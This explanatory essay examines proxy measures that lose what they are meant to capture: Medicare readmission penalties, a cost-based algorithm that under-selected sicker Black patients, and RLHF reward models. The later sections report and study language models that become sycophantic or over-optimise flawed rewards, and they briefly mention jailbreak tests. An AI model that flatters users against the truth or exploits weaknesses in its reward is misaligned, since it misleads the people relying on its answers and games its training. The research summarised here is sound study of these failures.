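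The results for pneumonia conflict, most likely because the teams adjusted differently for sicker patients. The raw death rate after discharge rose by 1.0 percentage point between 2006 and 2014. The adjusted rise was about 0.3 points when summed from the monthly trends in Khera and colleagues' analysis, and about 0.7 when summed from the changes between Wadhera and colleagues' periods. Khera and colleagues' method therefore attributes more of the rise to patients' worse health. Both methods rely on billed diagnoses, which became more numerous just after the announcement, so fuller paperwork could make patients look sicker under either method and hide some excess deaths. However, Khera and colleagues report that the unadjusted rates followed similar patterns. Patients may also have actually been sicker, because hospitals were admitting fewer people and perhaps treating milder cases elsewhere.

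The apparent effect of the penalties on mortality also depends on which deaths are counted. Deaths in hospital were falling while deaths after discharge were rising, as they would if hospitals sent dying patients home sooner. When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, the start of penalties was no longer significantly associated with mortality for any condition, though the announcement still was for heart failure. This measure is closer to what patients care about, since it does not improve when a patient dies at home instead of in hospital. However, better hospital care could have prevented enough deaths to offset additional deaths at home in these totals. Hospice care does not seem to explain the rise in deaths after discharge, which was similar when the researchers excluded hospice patients.

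Neither study can establish the cause, because the programme applied to nearly every hospital at the same time. The strongest reason for concern is that hospitals had a much larger financial incentive to reduce readmissions than to reduce deaths, up to 10 to 15 times as large by Wadhera and colleagues' estimate.

Black patients may have done better after heart attacks. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared death rates with projections from earlier trends. The rate among Black patients was 1.5 percentage points lower than projected, though the confidence interval nearly included zero, and the rate among white patients was about as projected. Readmission trends hardly differed between the two groups, so the programme's own measure would not have revealed this difference in survival.

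### Comparing hospitals with similar patients

Until 2018, CMS compared each hospital with the national average. A hospital in a poor district could lose money because its patients went home to damp housing and too little food and were readmitted, and the penalty left the hospital with less to spend on helping them. Since October 2018, CMS has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their Medicare patients who also qualify for full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

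Suppose the invented hospital belongs to a group with many poor patients, where the median ratio is 1.03 for both heart failure and COPD. Its excess for heart failure falls from 0.08 to 0.05, and its excess for COPD disappears. With the same modifier, the penalty drops from 0.56% to 0.33%, saving the hospital about $45,600 a year even though just as many patients return. In Healio's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program led to shift in excess readmission penalties* (2019), Karen Joynt Maddox, who led a study of the change, projected that hospitals serving the poor would pay over $22 million less in 2019.

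Comparing hospitals within peer groups makes the penalties fairer to hospitals, but it also builds worse outcomes for poor patients into the standard. If short staffing causes hospitals in poor districts to discharge patients badly, the group's benchmark includes part of that failure.

*Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) found a larger distortion that peer groups do not correct. Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers, grew from 19% of enrolment in 2007 to 54% in 2025, and tends to attract people who are healthier in ways that diagnoses do not record. Where it is popular, the patients left in traditional Medicare are sicker than their recorded diagnoses suggest. The penalties in the study were based only on these remaining patients.

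Chopra and colleagues recalculated the penalties of 3,203 hospitals for 2019 to 2022, using the share of Medicare Advantage patients as a stand-in for this hidden severity. On average, hospitals in the fifth with the largest share would pay $26,915 less a year, and those in the fifth with the smallest share would pay $30,736 more. The correction would move $284 million to $297 million a year between hospitals, more than half the total value of the penalties. Chopra and colleagues assumed that the link between Medicare Advantage and readmissions reflects sicker patients, not worse hospitals. They controlled for several signs of quality and local poverty, but could not observe severity directly.

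CMS has since changed the rules. The penalties that began in October 2026 count Medicare Advantage patients' readmissions and cover two years of stays instead of three. The calculation still leaves out payments for those patients, according to the American Hospital Association. Counting these patients should reduce the distortion that Chopra and colleagues found, because a hospital's record no longer omits its healthier patients, but the study's data end too early to test this.

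From October 2029 CMS will also penalise readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wadhera and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals had increasingly coded severe pneumonia as sepsis, so the pneumonia measure could miss the patients most likely to be readmitted. The new measure will cover many of them. Some hospitals objected that sepsis is too broad a diagnosis for fair comparison, and CMS gave them two years of confidential results before the results affect payments.

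### Better care and lost value

The programme should be judged against the payment rule it replaced, under which hospitals profited from readmissions. By that standard it probably did some good, since raw readmission rates fell and hospitals responded partly by improving follow-up care, as CMS wanted. The clearest loss is in the risk adjustment, because differences in patients' health that are missing from billing records may determine which hospitals pay half of the penalty money. Leaving deaths out of the measure could have done much more damage, but the evidence is too mixed to say that it did.

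CMS already measures both of the outcomes that the penalty leaves out. It measures deaths within 30 days of admission for five of the six conditions and procedures, and the results affect hospitals' pay through a separate programme. It also calculates "excess days in acute care", which includes time under observation and in the emergency department as well as readmissions. But CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) places that measure in a programme that pays hospitals for reporting data, whatever the results. A hospital can therefore still lower its readmission penalty by placing a returning patient under observation instead of admitting them, even though CMS counts the days.

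## Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

CMS counts readmissions after they happen. Many American health systems also try to find patients before their health gets worse and offer them "high-risk care management", which includes dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Each place is expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

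*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms for choosing which patients get extra help. The original value is helping the people who need it most. Patients' needs lead them to seek care, and care costs money. The algorithm predicts how much each patient will cost in the coming year, and the health system applies a cut-off to the prediction. The health system in the study automatically qualified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

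The algorithm predicted costs well, but equally sick Black and white patients did not receive equally expensive care. The loss came from using spending to measure need, so it occurred before the algorithm made any prediction and without anyone gaming the measure.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

Ruth and Carol, two hypothetical patients, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Ruth lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave, so she sees her specialists regularly. Carol has the same insurance, but her clinic is two bus rides away and she loses a day's wages whenever she goes. Treating each condition costs $5,000 a year for Ruth and $3,000 for Carol.

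| Step in the chain | Ruth | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Need: active chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Care received: outpatient visits | 15 | 6 |
| Money spent | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Predicted spending | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Above a cut-off of $15,000? | Yes | No |

The algorithm can make these predictions without knowing either woman's race or why Carol stays away. Last year's bills list fewer visits and tests for Carol, which is good evidence that she will cost less again. The algorithm predicts both patients' costs exactly, but at these prices Carol would need five conditions to reach the cut-off that Ruth would reach with three.

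A more accurate model of spending cannot help Carol, because $12,000 is already the correct prediction. A prediction is accurate if it matches the quantity it predicts, which programmers call the label. The label is a valid target only if it measures what the decision is supposed to be about. Accuracy tests compare the prediction with the label but don't check whether the label is valid.

### Sicker at the same score

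Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 people who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, all of them insured. The researchers had each patient's score, the previous year's insurance claims used to calculate it, and records of the patient's health and costs in the year the score was meant to predict.

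| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Annual cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, though the two groups' costs at a given score differed by only 3% or 4%.

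Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A comparison of total spending would not have shown this gap, because Black patients in the sample were sicker (an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20) and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Their mix of care also differed, with less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

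The study did not establish why less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Transport, work and childcare can keep poorer people from seeing a doctor even when they have insurance. Discrimination and distrust may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

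To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme with no health gap between Black and white patients at the cut-off. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why a check against cost found nothing

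A health system that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the algorithm sound and fair to both groups. The Society of Actuaries also tested for accuracy at predicting cost when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would also have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) concludes that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

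Obermeyer and colleagues found the loss because they also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which gave them evidence about need that did not come from the cost label. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

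Doctors also had information beyond the score, since they could examine their patients and read their records, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. If the programme had picked patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the same enrolment rates, the share would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised it to 26.9%.

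The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. Random selection would have captured 3.4%, and selection by predicted health would have captured 6.4%. Doctors' judgement was only partly responsible, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Still, having someone who knows the patient near the end of the chain may not restore what the score left out.

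### Retraining on other labels

The researchers then trained three models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. All three excluded race and used the same training method. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

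| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected group accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as before. This weakens the best defence of predicting total cost, which is that the programme was partly meant to save money, so the manufacturer had a reason to look for expensive patients. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system interested only in savings would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable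 cost, which would also have selected more Black patients.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% to changing the label, but those figures come from the simulated swaps. The simulation used conditions recorded during the year being predicted, which would not have been available to an algorithm in advance, and it replaced white patients with Black ones but never the reverse. It therefore measures the health gap at the cut-off. The increase from 14.1% to 26.7% is better evidence of what a new label could achieve.

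### How well the study measured need

The count of chronic conditions has the same flaw as cost, though a milder one. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so someone who rarely sees a doctor can look healthier than they are. Black patients made 4.31 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.94 for white patients, and may have had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap in health would be wider than the study found, and a model trained on diagnoses would miss part of it. But Black patients also had more hospital stays and emergency visits, which gave doctors other chances to record a diagnosis. The blood tests help because they measure severity directly, though only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

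Counting conditions also gives a mild thyroid disorder the same weight as heart failure. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference in annual spending fell from $1,801 to $1,144. More than a third of the original difference therefore came from which illnesses people had. They acknowledge that health has no single, precise measure.

Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients a care program would help most. Someone with five stable conditions may gain little from a nurse's calls, while someone with one badly controlled condition may avoid a hospital stay because of them. The paper notes that finding the patients who would benefit most is a question of cause and effect, and that health systems avoid it by assuming the neediest benefit most. Its comparisons rely on the same assumption. They are strong evidence that the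 algorithm ranked sick people incorrectly, but they do not measure how much healthier anyone would have become under a different ranking. A trial that enrolled patients at random could measure that.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, raised another objection in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The study covered one academic medical centre, and Burghard said that best practice is to combine several kinds of information when choosing patients. "The big question is, is it the tool or how the tool was used?" she said. The manufacturer's own data partly address this objection because they show the same gap far beyond one hospital, but they don't show how many other health systems relied on the score as heavily.

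### The vendor and the regulators

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with the same patients, inputs and training process. In 2019 they hoped to include further improvements in a future version. The researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

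GovTech reported that the product was Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth publicly thanked the researchers for validating that "the cost model was highly predictive of cost". It added that the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's knowledge mattered most. The first claim was true but did not address the choice of cost as the label. The enrolment figures weaken the second claim, at least for the hospital in the study.

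On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They called on the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, and described the results as "unlawful in New York", whether intentional or not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that no regulator had a rule the algorithm had broken. The New York officials disagreed, but their letter was a demand prompted by the study, not a legal ruling.

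In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule on AI and other tools that inform decisions about patients' care. Health care providers and other organisations subject to it must try to find and reduce any discrimination that results from using such tools, as The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. The rule covers even triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A court later struck down its gender identity provisions, but the others remain in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*.

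In 2026, however, HHS issued another rule that ended its use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and federal funding. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the consequences for health care. The case against the 2019 algorithm rested on its unequal results, since the algorithm excluded race and nobody had shown that its makers intended to disadvantage Black patients.

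Federal requirements are narrowing, so more depends on the health systems that buy these tools. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges health system leaders to demand transparency from vendors and provides a checklist for auditing a product before buying it.

### Choosing labels since 2019

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how many medical specialties have removed race from their clinical tools in response to concerns about bias. That reform would not have fixed the cost algorithm, which never used race. The gap came from its label, medical cost, so a review of only its inputs would have left the gap in place.

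The choice of inputs can still worsen the effects of a bad label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the 2019 case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model selects. If a developer adds the distance from each patient's home to the nearest clinic, the model predicts spending more accurately, because people who live far away use less care. But it also ranks them lower than equally sick people who live nearby, which makes it a worse guide to need.

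*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) tested the effect of the label more directly by comparing two simple models with the same inputs from the original study, one trained on cost and the other on the number of chronic conditions. Using the health label narrowed the gap by 0.47 conditions overall (interval 0.35 to 0.58), a large change in a group that averaged 1.35. The audit also searched for subgroups of patients for whom the predictions of illness were inaccurate. The model trained on cost erred for the same subgroups as the commercial score. For the model trained on health, the audit put an upper limit of a quarter of a condition on the error in every subgroup that one of its search methods found.

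Developers can now examine the choice of label before they build a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which was piloted on models of 30-day readmission, includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, from 2025, offers a statistical test called AEquity, which compares how well a model can learn each candidate label for different groups. On the data from the cost case, the test used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions and identify the least biased choice. Developers can therefore run it on a small sample, but only for labels that have already been recorded. An insurer that has only payment totals would have no health label to compare with cost.

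## Training a language model on human preferences

The developers of the cost algorithm trained it on a number that was already in the records. Chatbot developers have no such number, because nobody records how good an answer was, so they pay people to compare answers. They use the comparisons to train a language model, which is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

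Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together wants a true answer that they can act on. The developer turns wants like this into written guidelines for labellers, who choose between answers. A reward model predicts the labellers' choices, and the developer trains the language model to earn high scores from it. What the user wants therefore affects the answer only through these four steps.

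### Forty labellers and their instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. Finally, it used 31,000 customer prompts to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

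Part of the value could already be lost in the guidelines and the labelling. The labellers had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. The guidelines also departed from OpenAI's own priorities. For the training data, OpenAI asked labellers to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Doing the same in training would have required difficult design decisions, which OpenAI left to later work.

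Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside its training data with 69.6%. It was therefore about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller. This suggests that little is lost between the labellers' choices and the reward model, but the test does not measure whether the labellers chose the better answer.

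The process still preserved much of the value. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the models to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

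### How choices become a reward

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2.2 makes it 90%. The training loss for one comparison is

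−ln P(chosen answer preferred)

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

The developer then trains the language model to maximise the average of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its size. With β at 0.1, making an answer ten times as likely costs 0.23 points of reward. OpenAI included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Its main version also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had made it worse at some standard language tests.

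The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation pressure.

### What a choice leaves out

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey of the statistics behind the method, describes a real comparison in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, perhaps for the name, the caution or the length, but the data record only the choice. In *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, Parris (2026) suggests that merging such different reasons into one score may teach models to hide uncertainty, though he has not tested this.

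A choice between two answers also doesn't record how much better one answer is. Suppose people ask a chatbot how to lose weight. Answer A is a strict fasting plan and answer B is general advice about meals. For 90% of people, A is better than B by 1 point. The other 10% have a history of eating disorders, and A harms them, so for them it is worse than B by 20 points. The mean effect of choosing A over B is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points. But if everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, A wins 90% of comparisons, and the reward model that best fits those choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

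| Effect of A on 90% of people | Effect of A on 10% of people | Mean effect | Share choosing A | A's lead in the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | −1 | +17.9 | 90% | 2.2 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 2.2 |
| +1 | −20 | −1.1 | 90% | 2.2 |

The comparisons are identical in all three cases, so collecting more of them would not help. Some noise in people's choices does show how strong their preferences are, because people make more mistakes when the difference is small. If each person chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those with a 1-point preference would pick A only 73% of the time. A would then win about 66% of all comparisons and its lead would shrink to 0.65, but the harmful answer would still get the higher reward.

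The next link makes the harm more common. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the mean effect is −0.55 compared with always giving B. Training with β at 1 makes the model give A 90% of the time and lowers the mean effect to −0.99. With β at 0.5, the model nearly maximizes the reward by giving A almost 99% of the time, and the mean effect falls to −1.09.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

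Whether someone has had an eating disorder is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The paper's own example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but leaves poorer students without information they need to pay for college.

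Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when comparisons cover all pairs of answers equally, the fitted reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A earns an average of 1.2 points per labeller, B earns 1.4 and C earns 0.4. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most labellers prefer A to B. If C had not been included, A would have come first. The ranking of two answers can thus depend on which other answers are in the comparisons.

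Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, B would fall to 0.8 points and A would win. People who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But if hidden context affects all answers in the same way, apart from random variation, the fitted reward normally ranks them correctly. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can even be an advantage, since a model that followed the strongest feelings of a few people could be dangerous.

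Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the loss as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a trained model delivers. In the worst case, this ratio is about twice as high for standard RLHF as for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against rivals instead of fitting a score. When training limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, RLHF's worst-case ratio can be far higher, or even unbounded, depending on how the developer samples the pairs of responses to be compared.

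Hidden context can also come from the developer's guidelines. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which labellers chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds has no record of which instruction applied to each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

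| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the paper's proposed remedy. The reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and the developer uses a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. This recovers some of the information that the single score discarded, and nobody has to label the missing context.

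### Over-optimising the reward model

Even if labellers' choices were a perfect guide, the reward model would only approximate them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly that approximation fails as a language model is optimised against it. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on labels it generated and optimised language models against the proxies.

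They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the starting model's by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

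Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, when d is 2.5, equivalent to choosing from about 1,400 answers. When d reaches 5, the gain has disappeared. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

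Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fit the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping the training early. It did not produce a higher gold reward at any given distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

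Later work has supported this result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law they fitted, based on the number of comparisons and the distance from the starting model, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Developers can drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that such methods also over-optimise, and follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

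These experiments isolate the last two links and assume that the gold reward is what people want. OpenAI acknowledged in a post about the mathematics of best-of-n sampling that human preferences can also fail to measure what matters. If labellers overlook a false claim, the gold reward does not penalize it either, and the true peak comes earlier than the curve shows.

Developers often repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can entrench the reward model's mistakes as well as repair them. The language model learns to give poor answers that the reward model scores highly, and those answers become part of the data for the next reward model. In experiments with a small language model, the researchers prevented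 this by accounting for how its answers would affect later versions of the reward model.

### Sycophancy in choices and reward models

The most closely studied loss in preference training is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. This happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. For instance, when a user challenged its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

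To find out whether labellers had encouraged this, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature affected the labeller's choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects, but labellers also favoured truthful answers.

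The next experiment tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers compared an answer that agreed with the user with answers that corrected the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing, then compared it with an unexplained correction. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the agreeing answers, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

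Later audits describe more precisely what labellers reward. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts features from the answers automatically, without deciding in advance what to look for. Its method separates the preferences a dataset could reveal from those the labellers expressed. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, the labellers' choices can't show how much they value politeness. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten plain-language concepts explained much of the signal in each of six datasets. One was a preference for answers with several paragraphs and headers.

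Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) questioned whether agreement should count as a fault, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used an AI grader to assess how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset and who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
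|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are small, and often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The behavior a dataset rewards therefore depends heavily on which people the developer asks, which conversations they judge, and what instructions they receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even well-founded agreement could teach a model to associate reward with agreement itself, whether or not it is warranted.

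### How training amplifies a small bias

A slight preference among labellers can have a large effect by the end of the chain. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, this condition is met if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

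Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer over the correction 62% of the time, which gives agreement a reward lead of 0.5. The starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, training with a penalty β of 1 raises agreement to 41%. Reducing β to 0.25 raises it to 76%, well above the 62% of the time that labellers chose it. If corrections had the 0.5 lead instead, training with a β of 0.25 would reduce agreement to about 5%. A starting model that never agreed with the false belief would be unaffected, because training can only reweight answers that the model might already give.

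Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They used many factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 correct answers to each question. For about 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

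This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. The same reward can make sycophancy more or less common, depending on the question. Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model made some kinds of sycophancy less common, while reinforcement learning made others more common.

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, which is another proxy that training could exploit.

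### Sycophancy before preference training

None of this establishes that most sycophancy comes from preference training. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. Its three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers when a user objects, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and how far it flatters people who ask for personal advice.

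| Test and model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
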